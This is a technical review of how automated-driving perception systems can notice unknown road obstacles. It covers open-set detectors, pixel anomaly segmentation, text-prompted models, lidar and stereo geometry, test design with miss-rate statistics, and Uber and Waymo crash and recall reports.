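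Real street images have the same problem. Ilyas and colleagues left traffic cones and barriers out of their known classes, so training presumably taught the detector to treat any real cones in the NuImages photographs as background and painted ones as unknown.

### Deciding again about the same boxes

Some methods only reclassify boxes that the detector has already drawn. OCSI-Net, the detector in *Beyond Proposals*, handles cases where some boxes on an object are classified as known and others as unknown.

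It links any two predicted boxes with an IoU of at least 0.6 and treats each connected set as one group. It then cuts the area covered by the group out of the image and computes its features with DINOv3, a large network pretrained on images. A small classifier turns these features into one output per known class. OCSI-Net scales the outputs to a fixed length and computes

r = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c),

where ℓ_c is the scaled output for class c. If the scaled length is 4, a group with outputs 4, 0 and 0 has r = 4.0, and one with three equal negative outputs has r = −1.2. A group with r below a threshold counts as unknown, and OCSI-Net deletes its known-class predictions. Above the threshold, it deletes the "unknown" predictions instead. The boxes that remain keep their positions and confidences.

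On four splits of a bird dataset, this step alone raised average precision on unknown species by 5.5 to 7.7 points. The full method, which also changes the training loss, raised average precision on unfamiliar traffic signs from 9.9 to 13.0. Deleting contradictory boxes can raise average precision without adding new ones because it removes errors.

Every output box was already an input box, so this step cannot increase the share of unknown objects that have a box. A crate that the detector ignored belongs to no group, and OCSI-Net computes no r for it. The energy decision in ORE and density scores on detected boxes have the same limit.

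The step can also make the detector miss objects. If the only prediction on a crate is "car" and the group counts as unknown, OCSI-Net deletes that prediction and leaves the crate without a box. For braking, it would be better to label the crate a car than to miss it. *Beyond Proposals* also reports missed detections when the evidence for a group is weak.

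## Can the road be checked without relying on boxes at all?

A monitor can check the road without boxes by scoring every pixel and raising an alarm wherever the surface doesn't look like road. The earlier remedies all need a box on the obstacle at some stage, but this monitor scores a crate in the lane whether or not any network proposes a region around it. The share of obstacles that get a box therefore no longer limits unknown recall, which depends instead on how many obstacle pixels the monitor flags and how well it groups them into objects.

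### A score for every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, such as road, building or car. Mask2Former, a common choice, uses queries, as transformer detectors do. Each query outputs a set of class scores and a mask, which gives every pixel a probability of belonging to that query's region. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, combine these outputs into an obstacle score for a pixel x:

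S(x) = 1 − max over k of Σ_q C_{q,k} M_q(x),

where C_{q,k} is the score of query q for class k, and M_q(x) is the query's mask probability at x. The score is high when no known class fits the pixel.

Suppose one query has a score of 0.97 for road and another has 0.60 for car. On bare asphalt, the road query's mask is 0.98, so the road class gets 0.95 and the obstacle score is 0.05. On a crate, the road mask is 0.20 and the car mask is 0.30. Road gets 0.19 and car gets 0.18, so the obstacle score is 0.81. On a dark tyre lying flat, the road mask might be 0.85, which gives an obstacle score of 0.18. The monitor scores both objects, but with a limit of 0.5 it flags the crate and misses the tyre.

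The network trains on labelled asphalt, so road is a known class and ordinary road gets a low obstacle score. This largely avoids the false alarms on background that came with scoring rejected boxes.

### Results on four sets of road videos

Rai and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and two of their own on videos of road obstacles. Their stronger method, CC-SAM2, builds on SAM 2, a version of SAM that also handles video. They left SAM 2 unchanged and trained only a small decoder that outputs one mask per known class. A pixel gets a high obstacle score when all of these masks have low values at that pixel. The training videos show German streets without obstacles.

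Three of the test sets already existed. Rai and colleagues built the fourth, AsRO, by searching a large Chinese driving dataset for traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins and keeping only objects whose centre lay on the road. The table shows CC-SAM2's results in percent. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, the same pixel-level version that Li and Košecká used. The object score balances missed obstacles against false ones and counts connected groups of pixels, so a small obstacle matters as much as a large one.

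| Test set | Country | Frames | Obstacle pixels | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 | Object score | Best object score of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | Germany | 1,004 | 0.89 | 99.2 | 79.2 | 3.7 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
| Lost and Found | Germany | 1,779 | 0.73 | 98.4 | 57.8 | 6.2 | 14.7 | 46.7 |
| LidarSOD | India | 2,421 | 0.39 | 92.5 | 14.0 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| AsRO | China | 12,480 | 0.02 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

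(The share of obstacle pixels is the average precision of a random score, which is about equal to it.)

On AsRO, an AUROC of 98.8 comes with an average precision of 2.1 because obstacles are rare, making up about two pixels in 10,000. The threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels also flags 3.9% of the others, or about 390 in every 10,000, so roughly one flagged pixel in 200 is on an obstacle.

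Pixel measures can also hide missed objects. Suppose a test set contains a mattress that covers 9,600 pixels and four distant tyres that cover 100 pixels each. A monitor that flags only the mattress catches 96% of the obstacle pixels but only one obstacle in five. Most obstacles in these datasets are small, so this effect may partly explain why CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 on Lost and Found, while EAM, an image-based method with an FPR95 of 93%, had a much better object score. Scoring every pixel removes the limit set by missing boxes, but small obstacles can still go unnoticed.

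False alarms are the main drawback. All the methods that Rai and colleagues illustrate on the Indian videos marked many ordinary areas as obstacles, and more at night. They attribute this to traffic and street layouts that differ from the German training data. A pixel score that responds to unfamiliar asphalt can also flag repair patches, puddles, manhole covers, shadows and road markings. The detector that Schmarje and colleagues trained flagged the last two.

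Using several frames can remove errors that flicker between frames. It helps less with a shadow or a repair patch, which persists just as an obstacle does. In a separate test on SOS, CC-SAM2's average precision fell from 65.3 with two input frames to 16.9 with eight. Those frames were about a third of a second apart, and Rai and colleagues suspect that a higher frame rate would make longer clips useful.

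### Finding holes in the road

A car needs to know whether something is in its path, so alarms on trees and shop fronts are of little use. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, restrict the search to the road and group the pixels in four steps:

1. They take the mask of one Mask2Former query that consistently covers the road and keep the pixels with a probability above 0.5.
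2. They trace the outline of this region and fill it in, which closes the holes that objects leave in the road mask.
3. They subtract the original road mask from the filled shape. Each connected hole becomes a candidate obstacle.
4. CLIP compares the image patch around each hole with descriptions of 19 known classes, such as a normal car on the road. If the best match exceeds 0.8, the candidate counts as a known object. Otherwise, its pixels get an obstacle score of 0.99.

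Pixels outside the confirmed holes keep a score from Maskomaly, an earlier method that also uses Mask2Former's masks. For the 60×40-pixel crate, the road mask would ideally have a 2,400-pixel hole, and CLIP would find no good match among the known classes.

Adding these steps to Maskomaly raised average precision on 100 Lost and Found images from 17.2 to 67.4 and lowered FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. With extra descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road", average precision reached 75.0. On 30 images of small road obstacles from SegmentMeIfYouCan, FPR95 fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. On a set where unusual objects can appear anywhere in the image, average precision fell slightly, from 94.1 to 92.8. The method needs no retraining, but the road query is specific to one trained network, so an engineer who replaces the network has to find the query again.

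Yan and Elger also list a Mahalanobis score computed for each pixel. On the small road obstacles, its FPR95 was 26.1%, compared with 3.8% for a score based on the highest class probability. So covering the whole image isn't enough to make a density score reliable.

The holes depend on the segmentation. If the network labels the flat tyre as road, there is no hole for CLIP to check. A crate at the kerb might leave a notch in the road's outline instead of a hole, and an outline that closely follows the notch would exclude the crate. If a crate touches a parked car, the two could form one hole, which CLIP might classify as a car, so the crate would be missed.

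Grouping flagged pixels also requires a minimum group size. Suppose a 640×480 image contains 100,000 road pixels and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. If these 1,000 pixels are scattered, ignoring groups smaller than 200 pixels removes almost all of them. But false flags along the edge of a shadow could form an 800-pixel group and pass the threshold, and the rule would discard a distant crate that covers only 150 pixels (15×10).

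Text can also help suppress alarms before grouping. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains Mask2Former's features to match CLIP's representations of the names of known classes, which reduces false responses in the background. This should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar buildings and vegetation. Its effect on an unlabelled tyre depends on whether the tyre's features also move towards "road".

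### Judging boxes with SAM 3

Large models that accept text can also search for objects without a fixed class list. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and returns every instance of that concept in the image, each with a mask and a confidence. Each phrase is a separate query, so the computation grows with the number of phrases.

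*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM 3 to check an ordinary detector. If the detector reports a cow, the method prompts SAM 3 with "cow" and looks for SAM 3 boxes that overlap the detector's box with an IoU of at least 0.2. The score is the highest confidence among the matching boxes. In the paper's example, the animal is an elephant, SAM 3 finds no cow there, and the method flags the detection as unknown.

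SAM3-O2D2 prompts SAM 3 only with classes the detector has already reported and judges only the detector's own boxes, so it doesn't find new regions. If the detector reports a car but misses a tyre beside it, SAM 3 searches for cars and the tyre doesn't affect the result. If the detector reports nothing, SAM 3 gets no prompt. Detectors reported nothing in 37% to 76% of photographs chosen to contain only unknown objects, depending on the detector's training data and the photograph collection. SAM 3's image encoder still processes these images and computes features for the missed objects, but the method doesn't search those features.

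The method works very well on boxes the detector has already drawn. With the full BDD100K validation set as known data, AUROC was 98.0 on the COCO photographs and 98.5 on those from OpenImages. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested images that contain known and unknown objects together, where AUROC was 94.1. That test uses only detected boxes that overlap a labelled object, so it again leaves out objects the detector misses. The method can also catch ordinary detector errors, such as a wrong class or a box on an empty location. Nearly all of the 5% of boxes it rejected on PASCAL VOC images were errors of this kind.

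The same model could search for ignored objects if an engineer added a general prompt such as "object on the road". Görnhardt and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have tried such prompts on similar models.

### What "object on the road" assumes

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested several text-prompted detectors on 179 real Lost and Found images. Each image had one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels, so the test left out small, distant objects. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the obstacle exceeded 0.5, and the confidence threshold was only 0.1. For two of the detectors, the table shows how many of the 179 obstacles they found and how many other boxes they drew.

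| Prompt | Grounding DINO: found / other boxes | YOLO-World: found / other boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 154 / 1,888 | 22 / 0 |
| "object", "animal" and "person" | 167 / 2,540 | 84 / 561 |
| "object on the street" | 162 / 2,033 | 133 / 197 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 / 1,562 | 9 / 1 |
| "something on the street" | 100 / 2,400 | 40 / 71 |

An ordinary Faster R-CNN found 37. A general prompt can therefore recover most large obstacles that a detector with fixed classes would miss. Grounding DINO did so with the prompt "object on the street", but it also returned about 11 other boxes per image. Many of these may lie on real objects, since any parked car fits the prompt and some objects in the images have no label.

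The prompt relies on the model linking the word "object" to whatever lies in the lane. When "obstacle" replaced "object", Grounding DINO lost 44 of its 162 finds and YOLO-World kept only 9 of its 133. A thing is an obstacle because it is in someone's way, so the word gives little information about its appearance. Spilt gravel or a loose cable may also look unlike the things that training captions call objects.

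The phrase "on the road" also assumes that the model takes account of where things are. In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024) prompted Grounding DINO with "unusual items found on an isolated road". It marked objects beside the road in one image and ordinary cars in another. An engineer would therefore have to remove known objects and anything off the road in separate steps. Ilyas et al. also found that text-prompted detectors often did worse on small objects far from the camera.

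These models still use a form of proposal. Grounding DINO selects the image features that best match the text and turns them into queries. An object whose features match the text "object" poorly may get no query and so no box.

Where an object lies seems to matter more than what it is. Mütze and colleagues painted 20 invented objects into each scene, in place of the real one. The detectors missed none of these objects in most scenes, but almost always missed them in some. The same scenes were hard in several versions of the experiment. A monitor with this weakness could overlook a crate, a tyre and a dog in the same kind of spot, so adding more words to the prompt would probably not help much.

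### Measuring height instead of appearance

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a set of points in three dimensions. The simplest check fits a plane to the road, computes the height of each point above it, and groups nearby points that exceed a height limit, all without object classes. With a limit of 15 centimetres, a crate 40 centimetres high raises an alarm whatever it looks like, but a shadow or road marking doesn't because it has no height. The depth filter that Schmarje and colleagues used works on the same principle.

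The height limit can't be very low because the plane never fits the road perfectly. If the road starts to rise by 1% at the car's position, a plane that ignores the slope is wrong by half a metre at a distance of 50 metres. Every point on the road there would then be classified as an obstacle. More flexible road models reduce this error, but a strip of tyre tread 3 centimetres thick is still hard to tell from an uneven surface.

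Grouping points without classes can work at long range. *AevaScenes* (2026) tests a detector with no learned parts on data from a lidar that also measures how fast each point moves towards or away from the sensor. The detector keeps only the moving points and clusters them. For moving vehicles at 200 to 400 metres, its average precision was 0.41, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for four learned detectors given one frame without speed data. But it drops points that aren't moving faster than 0.7 metres per second, so it would discard a tyre lying still in the lane.

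A lidar network with fixed classes can miss an obstacle that stands well above the road. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair on the road that such a network labelled as road. They instead train a network to score every point, using examples made by raising patches of road by smoothly varying random amounts, and then cluster the flagged points into objects. They test it on STU, a set of driving sequences recorded with a 128-beam lidar that includes real road hazards and deliberately placed objects such as buckets and chairs.

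Average precision on single points rose to 61.3, from 5.2 for the best earlier method. Recall, the share of obstacles found, was only 25.6%, about the same as the 26.1% of MaxLogit, a much simpler score, so the gain came from fewer false objects. Recognition quality, which balances recall against precision, was 31.3, compared with 2.1 for MaxLogit. These figures imply that about 40% of the objects the new method reported were real, against about 1% for MaxLogit. A cluster counts only if it matches the labelled obstacle fairly well, so recall may understate how often the method flags at least part of an obstacle. The lifted patches also give the network little practice with objects that lie flat.

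A lidar measures less of an object the farther away it is, because its beams spread apart. Neighbouring beams separated by 0.2 degrees are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 at 100 metres. A crate 40 centimetres high then gets about two rows of points at 50 metres and one at 100, while a lower object may fall between beams. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) used roadside sensors to measure how sparse beams affect learned detectors. With 16 beams, recall for cars between 20 and 40 metres was 17% for one detector and 5% for another. Sensors with 80 or 128 beams generally did much better, but sparse points still affected detection of small and slender objects most.

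Stereo cameras estimate distance from the shift of a point between two images, called disparity. The disparity in pixels is f × b / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the point. With f = 2,000, b = 0.3 metres and cameras 1.4 metres above the road, the top of a 40-centimetre crate at 50 metres has a disparity of 12 pixels. Without the crate, that pixel would show road 70 metres away, with a disparity of 8.6. The difference of 3.4 pixels is easy to measure. For the same crate at 100 metres, the difference is 1.7 pixels, and for an object 5 centimetres high at 50 metres it is only 0.4. If the matching error is half a pixel, the 5-centimetre object can't be reliably distinguished from the road.

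An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and marks the cells where a sensor has detected something solid. Any object with volume can occupy a cell, whatever its class. But if the cells are 20 centimetres high, a strip of tyre tread 5 centimetres high shares its cell with the road surface.

Cameras and geometric sensors can partly make up for each other's misses. Suppose a pixel score flags 70% of obstacles, a lidar check flags 60%, and their misses are independent. Accepting an alarm from either would catch 88% of obstacles, while requiring both would catch 42%. Requiring both removes most alarms on shadows, but it also misses flat debris that only the camera can pick out. The 88% is optimistic because distant and low objects are hard for both to detect.

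## How can one test whether unknown road obstacles are noticed?

A fair test counts the obstacles that a system ignored, so the testers need a list of everything it should have noticed. The detector's class list is enough for cars and pedestrians, but for unknown objects someone has to decide whether a crate, a plastic bag, a drain cover and the wheel of a parked car belong on the list. That decision affects every result.

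### Which unknown objects should count?

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that detecting anything unknown is an ill-posed task. An image classifier only has to decide whether a whole image shows a known class, but a detector must also decide which parts of the image to box. It learns this from labels for the known classes, but unknown classes can be anything, so nobody can specify in advance what it should box. Telling it to box every "object" doesn't help, because the word has no fixed meaning. A car is an object, but its wheels, mirrors and headlights could be objects too.

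Hosoya and colleagues limit the task to named super-classes, such as animals, vehicles or traffic signs. The detector must find every member of the super-class and mark the ones it has no class for as unknown. Anything else counts as background. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that has to notice unfamiliar traffic signs in a remote area. Limiting the task this way makes the right answers definite, so a tester can compute average precision for unknown objects, which covers all confidence thresholds. Wilderness impact and absolute open-set error use a single threshold, and in Hosoya and colleagues' tests the ranking of the methods changed with the threshold.

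The comparison covers three methods made for unknown objects and two ordinary detectors combined with a simple rule. The rule divides a box's highest class score by its second highest and labels the object "unknown" if the ratio is below a limit. With a limit of 3, scores of 0.50 and 0.25 give a ratio of 2, so the object is labeled "unknown". Scores of 0.90 and 0.05 give a ratio of 18, so the object is assigned a known class. The table shows average precision on unknown objects.

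| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Faster R-CNN with the ratio rule | 34.2 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| FCOS with the ratio rule | 41.8 | 18.7 | 4.4 |

The ordinary detectors did best on animals and vehicles, and no method did well on traffic signs. Hosoya and colleagues acknowledge that the animal and vehicle training images may have contained unlabeled unknown objects, some of which the detectors could have learned as background.

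The scheme works well for a street sweeper, which is a vehicle. But a mattress belongs to none of the super-classes that a driving detector learns, so the scheme would count a bounding box around it as a false alarm.

### OpenImagesRoad and CODA

Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, extended the idea to many super-classes at once. Their benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, has 228,153 images with 1,120,348 labelled objects. They selected OpenImages photographs that contain a vehicle or street sign and no indoor object. Within each super-class, they treated a class as known if it was in the more frequent half and had at least 60 examples, and as unknown otherwise. This gave 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Images with unknown objects appear only in the validation and test sets, so the detector cannot learn to treat them as background.

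The table shows results for four detectors on test images that contain only unknown objects. OW-DETR++ is Ammar and colleagues' version of OW-DETR. It takes its pseudo-labels from the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels.

| Detector | Unknown recall (%) | Average precision, reported as unknown | Average precision, any class accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 82.3 | 45.4 | 32.5 |
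| RandBox | 60.0 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| OW-DETR | 39.1 | 1.6 | 18.8 |
| OW-DETR++ | 84.7 | 9.0 | 56.4 |

OpenDet and OW-DETR++ found almost the same share of the unknown objects, but OpenDet's average precision on the "unknown" label is five times as high. Recall ignores false boxes, and OW-DETR++ must have ranked many of them above the correct ones. OW-DETR++ is better at locating objects when the class doesn't matter. Ammar and colleagues attribute OpenDet's lower value in the last column to its tendency to box the same object twice, once as known and once as unknown.

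One version of average precision also accepts a known class from the same super-class, such as "airplane" for a helicopter. OW-DETR++ scored 37.9 by that measure. Since a car can still brake for an obstacle it has mislabeled, a road test should report two recall figures, the share of obstacles the system noticed under any label and the share it reported as unknown.

Recall above 80% is far higher than the few percent that Montoya and colleagues measured with a Faster R-CNN for driving scenes. The two tests used different detectors, images and unknown objects. In OpenImagesRoad, most of the unknown objects are closely related to one of the 50 known classes, which should make them easier to find.

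The class list that the French research organisation CEA publishes for the benchmark is a poor match for road hazards. The unknown classes include deer, kangaroos and barrels, which make sense for a road, but also ambulances and stop signs, because they were rarer than other members of their super-classes. Maples, castles, whales and submarines are also on the list, so many of the photographs probably don't show a road. The list has no class for mattresses, planks or loose tyres, and Ammar and colleagues deliberately deleted vehicle parts such as wheels. They count any detection outside the listed super-classes as false, so a detector that detected a tyre in the lane would lose precision.

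*CODA* (2022), a dataset from Huawei, comes much closer to real road scenes. Its 1,500 real driving scenes contain roughly 6,000 unusual objects, such as a dog crossing a street, from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%, which supports the concern that driving detectors miss many unusual objects on real roads. But average recall also falls when a box fits loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that the detectors overlooked 87% of the objects. Because the scenes were chosen for their difficulty, CODA can't show how often such objects occur or how many false alarms a system would raise on an ordinary drive.

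### What missing labels do to the results

Measured recall depends on which objects are labelled. Zhang and colleagues, who developed NAN-SPOT, relabelled the COCO-Mixed photographs by hand, and a second person checked each label. They dropped a few images where it was unclear what counts as an object, such as a bowl of soup with vegetables in it, and added objects that the original annotators had skipped, including traffic cones. The new set, COCO-Open, has 1,853 labelled unknown objects in 890 images, compared with 433 in 897 images before.

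| Detector | Unknown recall (%), COCO-Mixed | Unknown recall (%), COCO-Open | Absolute open-set error, COCO-Mixed | Absolute open-set error, COCO-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8 | 13.5 | 1,296 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 15.9 | 9.6 | 1,343 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 46.9 | 37.6 | 770 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.7 | 37.5 | 326 | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1 | 39.2 | 104 | 308 |

Recall fell for every detector, although the detectors and nearly all the images stayed the same. The original annotators had apparently labelled the more conspicuous objects. If the original 433 labels carried over, HYP-OW found about 34% of the added objects and 49% of the original ones, while CAT found about 8% and 16%. HYP-OW had the highest recall on COCO-Mixed but came third on COCO-Open, just behind PROB.

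The absolute open-set error roughly tripled for most detectors once more objects were labelled, because a box on a traffic cone, for example, could not be counted as an error until the cone had a label. Per labelled object, however, NAN-SPOT's error fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

Missing labels distort precision more predictably, by making it look too low. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, of which 30 lie on labelled unknown objects, 40 on unlabelled ones and 30 on nothing. Its measured precision is 30%, but its true precision is 70%. Even a perfect monitor would score poorly on this test, because its alarms on unlabelled objects would count as false.

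Missing labels can lower recall or, as COCO-Open shows, raise it. An unlabelled object is left out of both the number found and the total, so recall falls only if the unlabelled objects are easier to find than the labelled ones, or if boxes on them take up places in a limited list.

### Defining a relevant obstacle by place and consequence

For a road test, defining an unknown obstacle by its location works better than defining it by its category. A workable definition is an object that no known class covers, that is in or moving into the vehicle's path, and that a careful driver would brake or steer to avoid. A mattress, a deer and a pile of gravel all qualify, but a drain cover, an empty plastic bag and the wheel of a parked car do not.

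With this definition, annotators only have to label everything on the strip of road ahead of the car, which is feasible, unlike labeling every object in a street scene. Schmarje and colleagues counted false alarms on the road surface for the same reason. If two annotators disagree about a borderline object, such as a flattened cardboard box, the test can leave it out, so that neither an alarm nor a miss on it affects the score.

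The rule "a careful driver would avoid it" needs human judgement, so annotators should decide which objects meet it before they see the system's output. Otherwise they may be tempted to excuse its misses.

### How far away must the system notice an obstacle?

An alarm helps only if the car can still stop. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres each second. If the system takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the stopping distance is

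27.8 × 1 + 27.8² / (2 × 5) = 27.8 + 77.2 = 105 metres.

An object's height in the image is about f × h / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, h is the object's actual height and Z is its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 0.3 metres high and 105 metres away spans 2,000 × 0.3 / 105 = 5.7 pixels.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of a 0.3-metre object in the image |
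|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 18 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 105 m | 6 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 167 m | 4 pixels |

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its system detects the object only at 60 metres, the car has 32 metres left to brake after the reaction time. It hits the object at about 76 km/h.

Few detectors suit objects as small as 6×6 pixels. RetinaNet's smallest anchors only suit objects of at least roughly 14×14 pixels, even if the image is first enlarged 1.7 times.

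The usual overlap rule is also too strict at this range. If a 6×6-pixel box lies two pixels to one side of the object, its IoU is 24/48 = 0.50, so it barely passes even though it is good enough for braking. The same shift on a 60×60-pixel box gives an IoU of 0.94. For distant obstacles, the test could instead accept any alarm centred within half a metre (about 10 pixels at 105 metres) of the object.

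The results need a breakdown by distance and by object height, because an average over all distances would hide poor recall at long range. Suppose a system notices 147 of 150 obstacles closer than 50 metres, 70 of 100 between 50 and 100 metres, and 5 of 50 farther away. Its recall is 74% overall but only 10% beyond 100 metres, and the stopping distance at 100 km/h is 105 metres.

### Counting approaches instead of frames

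Testers can place obstacles on a closed road and drive towards each one at normal speed, counting each approach as one trial. The system passes if it raises an alarm before the car reaches the stopping distance and keeps the alarm on until the car responds. If the system runs at ten frames a second and waits three frames to confirm an alarm, the car travels another 8 metres in that time. With a stopping distance of about 105 metres, the system must therefore first detect the obstacle at about 113 metres.

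Suppose the system misses no obstacles in 300 independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% for p = 0.01 and even lower for higher miss rates, so the testers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%.

If testers see no misses in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss to support a limit of 0.1%. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and they would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to support 1% again. Each limit applies only to the conditions that the trials cover. If the report separates four distance bands and three object heights, each of the 12 combinations needs its own 300 trials without a miss to support a 1% limit.

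The weak assumption is that the trials are independent. A camera at ten frames a second records 300 frames of the same crate in half a minute, but these are close to one trial. Trials on the same stretch of road are also related. Mütze and colleagues found scenes in which detectors overlooked almost any object painted into them. If 5% of road scenes have this effect and the testers place 15 objects in each of 20 scenes, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the 20 is such a scene. A system with a true miss rate of 5% could then easily pass all 300 trials. If the scene decides the outcome, the sample size is really 20, which supports an upper limit on the miss rate of about 14%.

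Driving towards wooden crates in 300 places would provide good evidence of whether a system notices crates, but almost none of whether it notices tyre treads. A better sample would vary the object, road surface, light and lane position together. Someone outside the development team should choose the objects, so that the engineers can't adjust the system to them.

### False alarms per hour

A monitor that always raises an alarm would detect every obstacle, so testers should first decide how many false alarms are acceptable. They should then use ordinary drives to set the alarm threshold accordingly, and measure recall at that threshold.

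False alarms per hour of driving are easier to interpret than precision, because precision depends on how common obstacles are. Suppose a monitor notices every obstacle and raises one false alarm an hour. In a test drive with 99 obstacles an hour, its precision is 99%. The same monitor has a precision of about 0.1% on a road with one obstacle in 1,000 hours.

At ten frames a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so one false alarm in every 10,000 frames means 3.6 false alarms an hour. But a shadow that triggers the monitor in 20 successive frames would cause only one braking event, so testers should count it as one false alarm.

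The 3/n approximation also works for driving time. If the car drives 300 hours without a false alarm, the false alarm rate is at most about one per 100 hours with 95% confidence. The hours should include rain, low sun, bridges, road repairs and night, because a monitor can work well on dry asphalt and still raise a false alarm on every wet patch.

### Tracing each miss to its step

During the trials, the system should save all its proposals, refined boxes and class scores, along with the boxes it reports, because recall alone doesn't show what to fix. The testers can then run the adapted version of Miller and colleagues' procedure on every miss.

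Suppose the system misses the obstacle in 60 of 300 approaches. In 35 of these cases no candidate box fitted the obstacle, in 15 the detector classified a fitting box as background, and in 10 it reported a box but the density score accepted it as normal. A perfect density estimate could recover at most 10 of the 60. Scoring the discarded boxes might recover another 15. For the other 35, the engineer needs a better proposal stage or a check that works without boxes.

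The trace should use the frame at the stopping distance, because the cause of a miss can change with distance. At 105 metres the detector may produce no proposal for the obstacle, while at 40 metres it may produce a good proposal that the classifier labels as background.

### What crash and recall documents reveal

Public documents about automated cars give some idea of how such failures look on real roads, but most don't describe the software in enough detail to trace a miss. In the best-documented case, the system did detect what it hit. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked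 her until the crash but didn't predict her path correctly or slow down for her.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to soften an impact and relied on the operator, who was looking down. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) as it approached and at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian, so it covered roughly 100 to 110 metres after the first detection. Under the assumptions above, it could have stopped in about 61 metres. A pedestrian is not an unknown object in this report's sense, but the case shows that a car won't brake for an object labelled "unknown" unless its planning software acts on the label.

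Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has filed several software recall reports with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo wrote the descriptions in these reports itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed truck's motion, so the cars had evidently detected the truck but mishandled it.

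The software also detected the wooden utility pole that a car hit in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the car could hit a pole if the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", the map showed no hard road edge in front of it, it stood in the car's intended path, and nothing nearby made the car steer away. The system must have detected the pole to give it a score. The score seems to resemble the third condition in the definition above, whether a driver would avoid the object, and the software got the answer wrong.

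Collisions with chains and gates come closest to cases of overlooked obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven events that the regulator had cited and nine more that Waymo reported, between December 2022 and December 2024, all without injuries. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS is the automated driving system). That wording covers late or partial detection as well as a wrong reaction, so the cause is unclear from the report. A chain would be hard for a camera to detect, since at a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a chain 2 centimetres thick spans only two pixels at 20 metres.

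Two recalls from 2026 concern hazards that are not single objects, and the first covers flooded roads. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), a car that detected standing water on a faster road might slow down but not stop, so the system mishandled a hazard it had detected.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns construction zones on freeways. It describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo writes that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The report mentions no collision with an object and doesn't state whether the system had detected the cones.

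None of these six documents clearly describes a car that hit an object its system had not detected. Six documents are too few to show that such crashes are rare, and companies may describe a failure in general terms. The defect-cause field is marked "not reported" in the first three Waymo filings and is empty in the fourth. The Uber car also had lidar and radar, so its record is weak evidence about a camera detector working alone. Investigators would need the raw sensor recordings and the detector's internal candidates to establish that a system overlooked an object.
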